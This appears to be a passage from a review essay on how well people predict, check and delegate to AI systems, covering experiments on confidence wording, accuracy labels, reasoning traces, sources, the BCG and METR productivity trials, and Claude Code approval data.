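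The researchers compared these estimates with the model's internal confidence, which users don't normally see. For multiple-choice questions, this was the probability the model assigned to its chosen option. For trivia, they gave the model its own answer, asked whether it was true or false, and recorded the probability it assigned to "true".

Internal confidence had discrimination scores of 0.75 to 0.78, while participants scored only 0.59 to 0.60, barely better than guessing. Suppose a model gets 55% of questions right, as GPT-3.5 did, and a user keeps only the half they trust most. If confidence follows the same bell curves as before, choosing by the user's own impression raises the success rate to about 61%, while choosing by internal confidence raises it to about 73%. If each check takes 20 minutes, the user saves an average of about 17 minutes per task kept in the first case and 24 in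 the second, compared with 13 if they don't select.

Participants also overestimated the models' accuracy, especially on the multiple-choice questions. This may be partly because the researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models had low confidence, so anyone who expected ordinary performance would have been too optimistic. The selection of questions doesn't explain why participants were so bad at telling right answers from wrong ones.

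Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at judging whether a model's answer was correct. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words, and its short ones had 34. Some participants saw only a statement such as "I am not sure that the answer is [A]". Across the three models, people's discrimination between correct and incorrect answers was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the bare statement, a difference that could be due to chance. Similarly, in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), GPT-4's explanations raised people's confidence in predicting its answers to related questions from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, but their accuracy rose only from 61% to 63%.

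The wording also strongly affected trust, with participants trusting answers that began with "I am not sure" least, "I am somewhat sure" more, and "I am sure" most. Steyvers and colleagues then estimated the effect of matching the wording to the model's internal confidence. They had assigned the wording without regard to confidence, so they kept only the judgments where the two happened to match. In this subset, people were better calibrated and better at telling right answers from wrong ones, though still not as good as the model. This is a simulation of the benefit, because no participant used an assistant that always matched its wording to its confidence.

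Telling a model to sound unsure can also make its explanation worse. GPT-3.5 correctly answered that two carts have the same velocity after they collide and stick together. When the researchers told it to express doubt, it added that the carts might be moving in different directions, which is impossible if they are stuck together.

Matching the model's wording to its confidence didn't help participants answer the multiple-choice questions themselves. Most knew too little about the subjects. When they overruled the model, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. Better wording could still help a user who can consult another source, such as a colleague or the text of a statute.

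The remedy also requires a model whose confidence matches its accuracy. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Moore, 2026) found that current models are most overconfident on hard tasks and underconfident on the easiest ones. If a developer based the wording on these confidence levels, users would get too little warning on hard tasks, where they most need it.

### Experience, expertise and AI literacy

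Using a model doesn't necessarily make people better at predicting what it can do. In *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser* (2024), 246 people answered 20 logic questions from an American law school admission test with help from GPT-4o. Beforehand, they expected the AI to get an average of 16.5 right on its own. Afterwards, their average estimate was 17.7, although the AI's real average was 13.65. These estimates vary too much for a 20-point scale, so a few people must have entered impossible numbers, but these probably raised each average by less than a point.

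Participants thought they had answered 16.5 questions correctly with the AI's help, but they had answered 13 correctly. Those who rated their technical understanding of AI more highly overestimated their scores slightly more, and were no better at telling which of their answers were right. In Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, the researcher Welsch says AI literacy may be too technical to help people work well with AI.

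However, Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) report in *How to Assess AI Literacy* that people's ratings of their own AI literacy don't agree well with objective tests. The evidence on subject expertise also relies on self-ratings. In the experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, people who considered themselves knowledgeable about a topic were no better than others at judging GPT-3.5's answers on it (0.60 against 0.58, a difference that could be chance). Few participants were real specialists, so this doesn't show whether a tax adviser, for example, would be better than a layperson at spotting a bad tax answer.

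Feedback probably matters more than time spent with a model. Participants in the logic experiment apparently didn't learn which answers were right as they went along. Those in Dreyfuss and Raux's delegation experiment saw every result, and the researchers colour-coded the two kinds of problem for them. By the end, 55% had found the best policy with the chatty assistant and 73% with the black box. Users rarely get feedback this clear, particularly when nobody notices a mistake.

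Short lessons about AI have had mixed results. In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations* (2025), some high school students read a text about how ChatGPT works and where it fails. All the students then solved mathematics puzzles with ChatGPT's advice, half of which was wrong. They followed the wrong advice 52.1% of the time, and reading the text did not significantly change this. It did make students reject more of the correct advice, according to the University of Warwick's summary, so it may have done more harm than good.

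A workshop described in *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) did better. It improved how students used a language model in a science task but hardly changed how they rated their own knowledge of AI, and those ratings didn't predict how well they did. Practising on real answers may work better than reading a general warning, though the two studies differ in too many other ways to be sure.

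People with longer training can still be misled by a model's errors. NEJM Clinician summarises a trial in which 44 physicians, who had all completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy, worked through six invented cases and could consult GPT-4o's suggestions. Those whose suggestions contained serious planted errors scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning. Since every physician had taken the course, the trial can't show whether they would have done worse without it.

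### Short questions and low stakes

Most of these experiments used short questions with one right answer, which makes predictions easy to score but leaves out much of the work people delegate. A tax memo, for example, can be right about the rate and wrong about the deadline. A user who can't predict whether the whole memo will be correct may still know which paragraph to check, and a single estimate of success doesn't measure that skill.

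Vafa and colleagues' results are more informative about first impressions than about regular users' expectations, because participants saw one answer from an unnamed model and couldn't ask it anything. Someone who uses the same model every day has seen hundreds of answers and can repeat a question or try a harder one. The researchers also estimated how people generalise on average, and they note that individuals may differ and that habits may change as people get to know the technology.

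Participants also had little to lose. Vafa and colleagues paid $2.50 for about 12 minutes' work, and Dreyfuss and Raux offered bonuses of 10 to 30 cents per prediction. An accountant who might have to pay a client's penalty has much more reason to think carefully. Higher stakes may not solve the problem, though. The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* covers a 2026 experiment in which people could consult a model that was usually wrong on the questions. Paying these participants for good answers raised their accuracy from 9% to 16%, still below the 27% achieved by people without the AI.

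Individual users also can't learn from the experiments how good their own predictions are. The accountant could find out by writing down an estimate before opening each output and then comparing it with the result, as they would to correct the model's own estimates.

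## Experiments with disclosure to users

People who have seen only a few of a model's answers are poor at predicting when it will succeed. Several experiments gave people more information, such as an accuracy score, the model's reasoning, links to sources or a description of the training data. The best evidence of steering people away from errors is for accuracy scores and sources. Explanations that argue only for the model's answer mostly made people accept more answers, whether right or wrong.

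### The market for lemons

In 1970 the economist George Akerlof described what can happen to a market when sellers know how good their product is and buyers don't. Suppose half the used cars on sale are good ones worth $10,000 to a buyer, and half are bad ones, or "lemons", worth $2,000. A buyer who can't tell them apart will pay at most $6,000, so an owner who wants at least $8,000 for a good car keeps it. This raises the share of lemons and lowers what buyers will pay, and eventually only lemons may be for sale.

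A firm choosing an AI system has a similar problem, because the vendor usually knows more about the system's failures than the firm does. In theory, voluntary disclosure could solve this. If quality is easy to prove, the best seller proves it, the second best does the same to avoid looking worse than it is, and so on, until buyers can assume that a silent seller has something to hide.

*When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market* (Erlei, Cau et al., 2026) reviews evidence that voluntary disclosure often fails because sellers publish flattering results and withhold the rest. Compulsory disclosure has worked better. Prominent hygiene grades improved restaurants' practices and led customers to choose cleaner ones. But public report cards in healthcare also led some providers to select patients by risk, which can improve a provider's figures without improving its care. An AI developer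 could similarly train a model for whichever test the law required it to report.

### Choosing from ten AI systems

Erlei and colleagues built a small market of this kind to find out how people use such labels. Each of 330 participants made ten decisions on each of three tasks: judging whether a skin image showed signs of cancer, deciding whether to approve a loan, and judging whether a hotel review was genuine. For each decision, they could answer themselves or delegate to one of ten simulated AI systems, and they then learned whether the answer was right. A correct answer earned 30 coins, which the researchers later converted into a small cash bonus.

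Good systems were right 90% of the time and bad ones 15%. (One passage gives 15% as the bad systems' error rate, but the payoffs match 15% accuracy.) The researchers expected people to be right about 55% of the time on their own. Depending on the group, three, six or nine of the ten systems were bad. Participants knew that this number stayed the same, but not what it was. New systems replaced the old ones after every decision, so nobody could find a good one and keep using it.

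Some participants saw only the systems' names. Others also saw an accuracy score from testing, which was high for every good system and for a third of the bad ones. Those bad systems did well in tests but failed in use because of poor training data. A final group of 30 people, who had nine bad systems to avoid, saw the accuracy score and a label for training data quality. Only the good systems had high-quality data, so this group could identify the good systems with certainty.

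The accuracy score matters most in the middle case, where six of the ten systems are bad. All four good systems have high scores, as do two of the bad ones. The other four bad systems have low scores. Someone who picks at random has a 40% chance of getting a good system, and the answer will be right 45% of the time on average. People could expect to be right 55% of the time on their own, so delegating loses three coins per decision. Picking from the six systems with high scores raises the chance of a good system to 67% and the chance of a right answer to 65%, so delegating gains three coins per decision.

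An imperfect label can thus reverse the best decision if it is accurate enough. But if more than about 58% of the bad systems had high scores, participants in the middle case would again do better to answer everything themselves. This could happen in a real market if most weak models had trained on the test questions.

### Better choices, but no more delegation

With six bad systems in the pool, people delegated about 48% of decisions, and seeing the accuracy scores made no clear difference to that share. They should have delegated nothing without the scores and everything with them. The scores did help people choose between systems, reducing the odds of picking a bad one by about 60%, close to the two-thirds reduction from always choosing a high score.

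This earned them about 24 extra coins per ten decisions, or a little under one more correct answer. That is roughly the gain expected if people delegated as often as before but chose better systems. Delegating every decision to a system with a high score would have earned them about 16 coins more.

The scores also helped when only three systems were bad, adding about 36 coins per ten decisions. When nine were bad, they added only eight, which could easily be due to chance. In that case, even a high-scoring system had only a one-in-four chance of being good, so the best policy was to delegate nothing, but participants still delegated about a third of their decisions.

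Participants who saw no accuracy scores learned surprisingly little from the results of their own decisions. They overestimated the number of bad systems when there were three, underestimated it when there were six or nine, and didn't improve noticeably over the 30 rounds. The scores therefore provided information that participants had not gained from experience in this market. Real users might learn faster, since most use the same product repeatedly instead of facing ten new ones each time.

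People who could identify the good systems with certainty earned about 91 more coins per ten decisions than people who had equally bad pools and no labels. But those with labels delegated only about 58% of their decisions, even though the system available to them was right 90% of the time. This cost them an average of 147 coins over the whole experiment, or about five correct answers. They may have been overconfident in their own judgment, wanted to stay in control, or distrusted AI despite the labels. The experiment didn't test these explanations.

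Erlei and colleagues conclude that regulators should favour simple, enforceable labels over exhaustive reports. The results support this for labels that report measured accuracy, but they are much weaker evidence for publishing training data. The data-quality label in the experiment was always truthful and was designed to make the system's performance clear, whereas nobody can work out a success rate from a real training summary.

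A small flaw in the label would have removed most of its value. Three of the nine bad systems had high accuracy scores. If one of those three had also been labeled as having high-quality data, participants would have had to choose between one good system and one bad one. The answer would then have been right 52.5% of the time, slightly below the 55% expected of people working alone.

Participants also had no way to check an answer before accepting it. In the 60-minute example, someone who can check answers saves time on average by delegating to a system that is right 45% of the time. An accuracy label is less useful to that person than to someone who must accept the result without checking it.

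### Describing the training data

An earlier study, *Data-Centric Explanations* (Anik and Bunt, 2021), tested descriptions closer to real documentation. It adapted Gebru and colleagues' datasheets for people without technical training. Its prototype answered questions under five headings: how the data was collected, whom it described, recommended uses, possible problems and general facts. Users could choose which questions to open.

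They first interviewed 17 people, mostly from outside machine learning, about systems that make decisions in areas such as hiring and criminal justice. All of them liked the idea, and 16 thought such information could affect their trust. More than half had not known that these systems could be unfair. One assumed that a computer program would be fair because computers are accurate. A note that the data left out part of the population could be very useful to someone who believes that.

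The two machine-learning experts were less enthusiastic. One worried that the public wouldn't understand some of the details, and that a list of possible problems would lead people to complain whether or not the system was fair. A few other participants found the answers too shallow.

In a second study, 27 people considered four imagined systems with these explanations. They felt that the information helped them reflect on the training process and that it mattered most for high-stakes systems. The study measured what people thought of the systems, but not whether they used the good ones more and the bad ones less. One person in the first study said that the information would increase their trust unless it revealed gaps or errors. A developer could therefore gain trust by publishing a tidy but uninformative description. The same researchers later proposed studying such side effects in *Understanding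 and Mitigating the Negative Consequences of Training Dataset Explanations* (Anik and Bunt, 2023).

These studies suggest a useful format for an accountant choosing a model for Polish tax questions, but they don't show that it would lead to a better choice. A fair test would give some accountants real training summaries and others a short list of success rates by subject, then compare how often each group picked the model that did best on their own files.

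### Showing the model's reasoning

Labels help people choose a system, but once it has answered, they still have to decide whether to accept the result. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) studied this decision by giving high-school graduates mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from the entrance exam for India's leading engineering colleges. The participants knew enough to follow an explanation, but usually not enough to solve the problem themselves.

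Each person judged eight answers from DeepSeek R1, four right and four wrong, and earned $0.25 for every correct judgment. There were five groups of 25 people. One group saw only the answer, and each of the others also saw one addition, which was the full reasoning trace, a summary of the trace, an explanation of why the answer was right, or arguments both for and against the answer. Other models wrote the summaries and arguments.

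The third column gives the share of wrong answers that people accepted, calculated from the paper's recall (the share of right answers that people accepted) and precision (the share of accepted answers that were right). When people saw only the answer, recall was 60.9% and precision was 53.3%. The experiment had equal numbers of right and wrong answers, so people accepted 60.9 × 46.7/53.3, or about 53%, of the wrong ones.

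| What people saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct judgments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% | 54% |
| Full reasoning trace | 76% | 55% | 60% |
| Summary of the trace | 65% | 52% | 56% |
| Explanation of why it is right | 75% | 58% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 60% |

The paper also directly reports acceptance of wrong answers. Those figures differ from the derived ones by at most about a point, which doesn't affect the comparison.

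In Palod and colleagues' study, people who saw the full reasoning trace made as many correct judgments as those who saw arguments on both sides. They accepted more right answers than people who saw nothing extra, but hardly any more wrong ones. Palod and colleagues therefore overstate their results when they conclude that traces and one-sided explanations persuade people without informing them, and that only arguments on both sides help people tell right answers from wrong ones.

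The paper also states that traces and one-sided explanations significantly increased "false trust", which it defines as the share of accepted answers that were wrong. But by that definition, false trust was highest when people saw only the answer, at 47%. It was 42% with the trace and 41% with explanations of both sides.

Palod and colleagues report no significance tests for these comparisons, and the groups were small. Each figure for wrong answers rests on about 100 judgments. Even if every judgment were independent, two displays would have to differ by about 14 points for chance to be an unlikely explanation. Showing arguments on both sides reduced acceptance of wrong answers by only six points compared with the answer alone, and by 11 compared with the one-sided explanation. The 15-point rise in acceptance of right answers with the trace just passes a simple significance test, but it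 might not pass one that accounted for each person making several judgments or for the number of displays compared.

Which display is best also depends on how often the model is right. Suppose people accept right and wrong answers at the rates in the table and have no way to check the answers. In the 60-minute example, if half the answers are wrong, users lose an average of 36 minutes per task with arguments on both sides and 44 with the trace, so they would do better to reject every answer. If 85% of the answers are right, they gain about 18 minutes with arguments on both sides and 19 with the trace, compared with 12 for the answer alone and 15 for accepting everything. These figures leave out reading time, which could easily cancel the advantage of a long trace.

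People were poor judges of which traces had helped them. When they rated a trace helpful, they accepted 87% of the answers and judged 56% correctly. When they rated it unhelpful, they accepted 36% and judged 67% correctly. An unconvincing trace may be a useful warning, but people may also have rated a trace unhelpful because they had already decided the answer was wrong.

The arguments against an answer were sometimes generic. In one example, the model correctly solved an integral using the symmetry of a function. The argument against its solution listed possible mistakes with that method, such as treating an even function as odd, but identified none in the solution. Such a list could still help a reader who knows what to look for. An accountant could also ask for arguments against an answer, but should expect objections even when the answer is right.

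### Formats that make errors easier to find

The layout of a trace can affect how easy it is to check. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026) compared six formats. The 50 participants, recruited through announcements in university classes, looked at GPT-5's solutions to problems in arithmetic, logic and factual research. The researchers planted one error, either a wrong calculation or a false premise, in some of the traces and asked participants to find the step where it occurred.

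| Format | Preferred overall | False alarms on correct traces | Planted errors located |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 6% | 12.5% | 60.0% |
| Plain step-by-step reasoning | 22% | 7.7% | 95.5% |
| Most common answer from several attempts | 0% | 12.5% | 73.2% |
| Plan, then solution | 26% | 19.2% | 57.1% |
| Series of smaller problems | 22% | 20.8% | 90.5% |
| General template applied to the problem | 14% | 17.4% | 52.2% |

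Participants preferred the format that gave a plan followed by a solution, but they found errors far more reliably in plain steps. Splitting the problem into smaller ones also worked well for locating errors, though it produced the most false alarms. A product team that chose a format based on users' preferences could therefore make errors harder to find.

The rates are imprecise because each person judged only one trace in each format, and the gap in false alarms between plain steps and smaller problems reflects only a handful of judgments. People also saw the same problem in all six formats, so they may have spotted an error in one version because they remembered another. The gap between plain steps and a plan in how often people located errors is large enough to be more convincing.

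These traces were much easier to check than most real ones. They averaged fewer than four steps, and participants knew they were looking for errors, while someone reading a tax memo may not be. The study also had no group that judged answers without seeing any reasoning, so it is better evidence about how to lay out reasoning than about whether to show it.

### Sources and contradictions

Sources did more to help people reject wrong answers. For *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) first watched 16 people think aloud while using ChatGPT to answer factual and mathematical questions. Participants looked for sources to confirm details and took contradictions as a sign that an answer was unreliable. The researchers then tested these cues in an experiment in which 308 people answered difficult questions with help from an imaginary model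 called Theta.

The researchers prepared Theta's responses in advance using ChatGPT and Perplexity, a search product built on language models. This let them vary whether the answer was right, whether it came with an explanation, and whether it linked to sources. Every participant saw a mixture of these responses.

Explanations made people more likely to accept both right and wrong answers. Sources made them more likely to accept right answers and less likely to accept wrong ones. Sources increased acceptance of right answers less than explanations did, but in the 60-minute example an unnoticed failure wastes four times as much time as a success saves, so a user who can't check the answers would give up several right ones to avoid one wrong one.

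Sources probably help because people can check the answer against something outside the model. A fluent explanation comes from the same model that made the mistake, and readers may take its fluency as a sign of quality. With a link to the current VAT act, the accountant can check whether the rate is there, but only by opening the link. Kim and colleagues cite an earlier experiment with AI search in which participants rarely opened the links, and other research that found inaccurate sources and unsupported statements in popular AI search products.

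People also accepted fewer wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself than when it was consistent or when there was no explanation. The evidence for this is weaker. Only three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contained contradictions, and these had arisen naturally, so something else about those three questions may have made people suspicious.

Products could mark contradictions for the reader, such as a memo giving a filing deadline as the 20th in one paragraph and the 25th in another. However, an answer without contradictions can still be wrong.

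Participants given an explanation, sources or both were also more confident in their answers and less likely to want to ask a follow-up question. Skipping the follow-up saves time when the answer is right, but a follow-up to a wrong answer might have exposed a contradiction.

### When trust falls and behaviour doesn't

More detailed sourcing may make people more sceptical without changing what they do. In *PaperTrail*, Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues (2026) built an interface that splits a model's answer into separate claims and matches each one with claims and evidence in a set of research papers. It marks claims it can't match and lists relevant points the answer left out. They compared it with an ordinary interface that already linked sentences in the answer to passages in the papers.

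Twenty-six researchers at NASA used both PaperTrail and an ordinary interface to edit drafts of about 300 words written by a language model. One draft compared four papers on Mars exploration, and the other defended one of those papers against criticism. The researchers' average trust in the model was 3.68 out of 7 with PaperTrail and 4.22 with the ordinary interface, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. But they kept about the same amount of the model's text with each interface, averaging 0.75 with PaperTrail and 0.73 without it on a scale where 1 means no changes.

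Lack of time was a likely reason. The researchers had asked participants to aim for about 20 minutes per task, and many complained that the system was slow. One participant said the time limit made them rely on the AI more and check less. PaperTrail was also harder to use, scoring 4.48 for usability against 5.05. If a warning takes effort to investigate, a busy person may doubt the text more without changing it.

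The amount of editing is a crude measure of reliance, however. Someone who carefully checked a draft and found it correct would leave it unchanged, and so would someone who never read it. The researchers didn't plant errors in the drafts or score the finished texts for accuracy, so the result doesn't show whether PaperTrail helped people remove mistakes. Correcting one wrong number hardly changes the amount of editing, though it could matter more than rewriting a whole paragraph.

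Twelve of the 38 people who completed the study had unusable data, in some cases because the system was too slow to engage with. The remaining participants were volunteers who faced no consequences for a bad summary of Mars missions. They might have checked more carefully if they had been submitting a paper under their own names. Still, the study is a good reason to measure what people do with a disclosure as well as how they feel about it.

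### Displayed confidence

A confidence score is quicker to read than a list of claims, but the evidence is mixed on whether it improves decisions. Palod and colleagues describe a 2020 experiment by Yunfeng Zhang, Vera Liao and Rachel Bellamy in which people's trust followed the confidence scores, but their decisions became no more accurate. People could not tell correct outputs from incorrect ones with similar scores.

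A confidence score is useful only if the user does something different when it is low, such as checking the answer or doing the task by hand. Even professionals may find this difficult. Erlei and colleagues cite research in which radiologists made better decisions when an AI tool's signal was certain, but failed to adjust their beliefs properly when it was uncertain. The score also has to be informative, and many models give high confidence to wrong answers.

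Martin-Boyle and colleagues summarise a set of experiments in which marking uncertain words, or withholding the direct answer, led people to accept fewer wrong answers. These measures often slowed people down, however, and didn't reliably make them better at judging which answers to rely on.

Suppose users cannot check the model's answers, they accept 80% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones, and a warning lowers both rates by 20 percentage points. In the 60-minute example, if the model is right half the time, the warning cuts the average loss per task from 48 minutes to 30. If the model is right 85% of the time, the warning cuts the average gain per task from about 19 minutes to 16. Whether a warning helps or harms users can therefore depend on how often the model is right.

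Highlighting the uncertain parts of an answer may be more useful than a general warning because it shows people where to look. Martin-Boyle and colleagues cite a laboratory study in which such highlighting helped users catch errors. With it, the accountant could check two marked figures in a memo instead of all of them.

Checking only the marked parts saves time if few enough errors fall outside them. In the 60-minute example, checking the whole memo gains 31 minutes per task at a success rate of 85%. If checking only the marked parts takes ten minutes instead of 20, the accountant gains more time that way as long as the quicker check catches more than about 72% of failures. If it catches 60%, it gains only about 27 minutes per task, and the accountant should still check the whole memo.

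## Delegation in real work

Participants in the disclosure experiments mostly judged answers to questions that researchers had picked. At work, people choose which tasks to delegate, usually know the subject, and have to deal with the consequences. Two experiments tested how well people do under similar conditions. Both used models that are long out of date, so they are better evidence about people than about what AI can do.

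### Consultants with GPT-4

*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues, describes a 2023 experiment with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. Some worked without AI, some had GPT-4, and some had GPT-4 plus videos and documents on how to use it. Their performance could affect their annual bonuses, so they had more at stake than most participants in laboratory studies.

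About half of the consultants developed an idea for a new shoe through 18 short tasks, such as dividing the market into segments and drafting a press release. The researchers had checked beforehand that GPT-4 could do this kind of work from simple instructions. Those with GPT-4 completed about 12% more of the tasks and worked about 25% faster than those without it, and graders scored their answers at least 30% higher.

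The other half had to recommend which of a company's brands had the most potential for growth. The spreadsheet they received looked complete, but interviews with company insiders contained details that changed the answer. The researchers had adjusted this task until GPT-4 tended to get it wrong without human guidance.

| Group | Correct recommendations | Average time | Coherence score |
|---|---|---|---|
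| No AI | 84.5% | 38 minutes | 5.9 |
| GPT-4 | 70.6% | 31 minutes | 6.9 |
| GPT-4 and training | 60% | 26 minutes | 7.3 |

The consultants with GPT-4 wrote more coherent recommendations, but these were more often wrong, so a manager who judged by the writing would have preferred the worse advice. Training the consultants to use GPT-4 seems to have increased errors further, though the 11-point difference between the two GPT-4 groups could be due to chance. If correcting a wrong recommendation took 240 minutes, as in the 60-minute example, using GPT-4 without training would have saved seven minutes per task but added an average of 33 minutes spent correcting extra mistakes.

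The consultants were experts doing familiar work. Their firm uses similar cases in its job interviews, and the two sets of tasks were meant to be about equally complex. Evidently, the consultants couldn't use their knowledge of the subject to predict which tasks GPT-4 would get wrong. A success rate for "business" wouldn't have helped either, because both sets were business tasks. They needed to know how well GPT-4 did on cases where the interviews contradict the spreadsheet.

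The experiment doesn't show how often consultants face tasks like the second one, because the researchers designed that task to be difficult for GPT-4. A 2026 model might well notice the details in the interviews.

### Developers who thought they were faster

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial run in the first half of 2025 by METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do. Sixteen experienced developers listed 246 real tasks from open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. The tasks took about two hours each. A simulated coin flip decided whether the developer could use AI on each task. When AI was allowed, developers mostly used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

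Before starting, the developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%. Afterwards, they believed it had cut it by 20%, but tasks actually took 19% longer when AI was allowed. On a job that takes an hour without AI, they would have thought they took 48 minutes when they took about 71. Outside experts were no more accurate, with economists predicting a saving of 39% and machine-learning researchers 38%.

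The developers were free to ignore the AI even when they were allowed to use it. If they had known which tasks it would speed up, they could have used it only for those, and having the option would not have slowed them down. The slowdown therefore suggests that they delegated work they would have done faster themselves. Alternatively, some may have accepted slower work because it was less tiring, or used AI more than usual because they were in a study about it.

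People could be this wrong about work they had just done because a developer who finishes a task with AI never sees how long the same task would have taken without it. The accountant in Kraków has the same problem, and could copy METR's solution by tossing a coin before each of the next few dozen VAT returns to decide whether to use AI, then recording how long each return takes.

The study had only 16 developers, so the size of the slowdown is very uncertain, with a plausible range of 2% to 39%. The developers also knew their code unusually well and worked on projects with strict quality standards, which leaves less room for AI to help. Becker and colleagues stress that the result doesn't carry over to other settings or to later models.

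### Why METR couldn't simply repeat the trial

METR started a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. In February, METR (2026) published results that suggest a speed-up. Tasks took 18% less time with AI for the returning developers and 4% less for the new ones, but both estimates are compatible with no effect.

METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low. Some developers refused to take part because they would have had to do half their work without AI. Among those who took part, 30–50% said they held back some tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Developers who ran several AI agents at once found it hard to tell how long any one task had taken.

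This argument depends on the developers' own belief that AI would have helped most with the tasks they withheld, and the first trial showed how wrong such beliefs can be. But a developer who expects to save 18 hours out of 20 can greatly overestimate the savings and still save time. The tools had also improved a great deal. I think METR is probably right that developers now work faster with AI, but nobody has a good estimate of how much faster.

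Surveys can't reliably measure how much AI helps people work. When METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April, the median answer was that AI made them three times as fast. The median answers to three questions about how much more valuable their work had become were between 1.4 and 2 times. METR's own staff, who knew about the first trial, gave lower estimates than any other group. Seven people claimed at least a tenfold increase in value on two or more questions. METR could look at public work by two of them and concluded that both had overstated the increase. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, so the sample may be far from typical.

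The difference between speed and value matters for the threshold rule. Suppose an agent takes an hour to build a dashboard that would have taken the user ten. The user has gained nine hours only if they would otherwise have built it by hand. If they would never have built it, the gain from success (G in the rule) is the dashboard's value to them, which may not justify the time it takes to check. A user who counts nine hours saved in that case will overestimate G and delegate too much.

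### What users approve

Companies that run AI products can see what their users do, so they don't have to rely on users' memories. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers Claude Code, the company's programming agent. At the time, Claude Code by default required users to approve each action, such as running a command, but they could turn this off. People with fewer than 50 sessions approved all actions automatically in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for people with around 750 sessions.

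Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (the work that follows a user's message), compared with 5% for new users. The most common reason, given for 32% of interruptions, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. Anthropic concludes that people move from approving each step to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong. That may be right, but people who stay for 750 sessions may also have trusted the agent more from the start.

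Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of permission requests. Users may have clicked without reading, or they may have read carefully and nearly every request was harmless. The logs look the same in both cases because they don't record which requests deserved a refusal.

Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on a coding task and replaced one approval request with an obviously dangerous command. Only 13.6% refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful. Anthropic also used the result to justify replacing most of these requests with an automated check, so it had an interest in making human review look weak. That check became the default on most individual and team plans in August 2026, so the earlier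 figures describe a way of working that is already disappearing.

Approving requests without reading them can be a sensible use of time. Suppose one command in 1,000 is dangerous and takes 240 minutes to repair. A user who catches 13.6% of dangerous commands saves an average of two seconds for each request they read, which is probably less than the reading takes. But if the dangerous command would wipe a customer database and create 1,000 hours of work, the average saving is about eight minutes per request. Users who see the same kind of approval prompt in both situations can easily start treating them alike.

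Users were much more critical of plans, rejecting 39% of those Claude presented for approval before starting. Some of these users may have changed their minds about what they wanted. But plans come up far less often than permission requests, and it's easier to tell whether they fit what the user meant, so reviewing plans seems a better use of limited attention.

### What they hand over

The June 2026 edition of Anthropic's Economic Index, a regular report on how people use Claude, rates how much each conversation left to the model's judgment. Users left the most to Claude when they wanted apps, websites, games or presentations, and the least when they wanted calculations, translations or answers to questions (Anthropic, 2026).

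How much people delegated also depended on the product. A typical conversation that produced a blog post or article had 13 rounds in the chat and office products, while a typical Claude Code session that produced one had a single instruction. Part of the overall gap in autonomy remained when the products used the same model, so people's willingness to delegate depends on more than what the model can do.

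A low rating doesn't mean that the user checked the result. Translating a text leaves the model little freedom, but a user who can't read the language accepts the whole translation on trust. The owner of a website can open it and see whether the buttons work, even though building it leaves the model a lot of freedom.

Businesses that connect Claude to their own software have tended to delegate more fully. In September 2025, Anthropic classed 77% of their uses as automation, where the model does the task with little input from a person, compared with about half of the uses in its chat app. PPC Land reports that the business share had fallen sharply by February 2026. Here too, an employee may be checking the output where Anthropic can't see it.

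Anthropic has also tried to measure which users succeed. For *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), the company had Claude read about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and rate each user's expertise in the task at hand. A user could count as an expert without knowing how to program. One of the company's examples is an accountant who has never used Python but knows exactly which reconciliation rules a script must enforce and notices when the script mishandles a month-end case.

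Users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of the decisions about how to do it. Claude rated a session a "verified success" if it judged that the user had achieved their aim and found hard evidence of it, such as passing tests. Novices' sessions met this standard 15% of the time, compared with 28–33% for users rated intermediate or above. Occupation mattered less than expertise. Among sessions that produced code, the ten largest occupational groups all had success rates within seven percentage points of the rate for software professionals.

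The ratings of expertise and success aren't independent, so they don't establish that knowing the subject makes delegation work. Claude rated expertise partly by what users asked it to verify and by whether they corrected it more than it corrected them. Someone who asks for tests therefore looks more expert and also produces the evidence that counts as verified success. The consultants were also experts, and GPT-4's output still misled them. One likely difference is that a programmer can run the code during the session, while nobody can test a brand recommendation that quickly.

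Anthropic cannot tell from any of these logs whether users' trust was warranted, because it observes neither how likely the model was to succeed on each task nor what happened to the output afterwards. For example, a script may pass its tests but fail next month, and an answer may be correct even if the user accepted it in five seconds.

### How often people say they check

The University of Melbourne and KPMG surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries in late 2024 and early 2025. According to the key findings reprinted by The New Times, 66% rely on AI output without evaluating its accuracy, and 56% are making mistakes in their work because of AI. As worded, the much-quoted 66% figure could include people who only occasionally skip a check, so it doesn't show that two-thirds of people never check.

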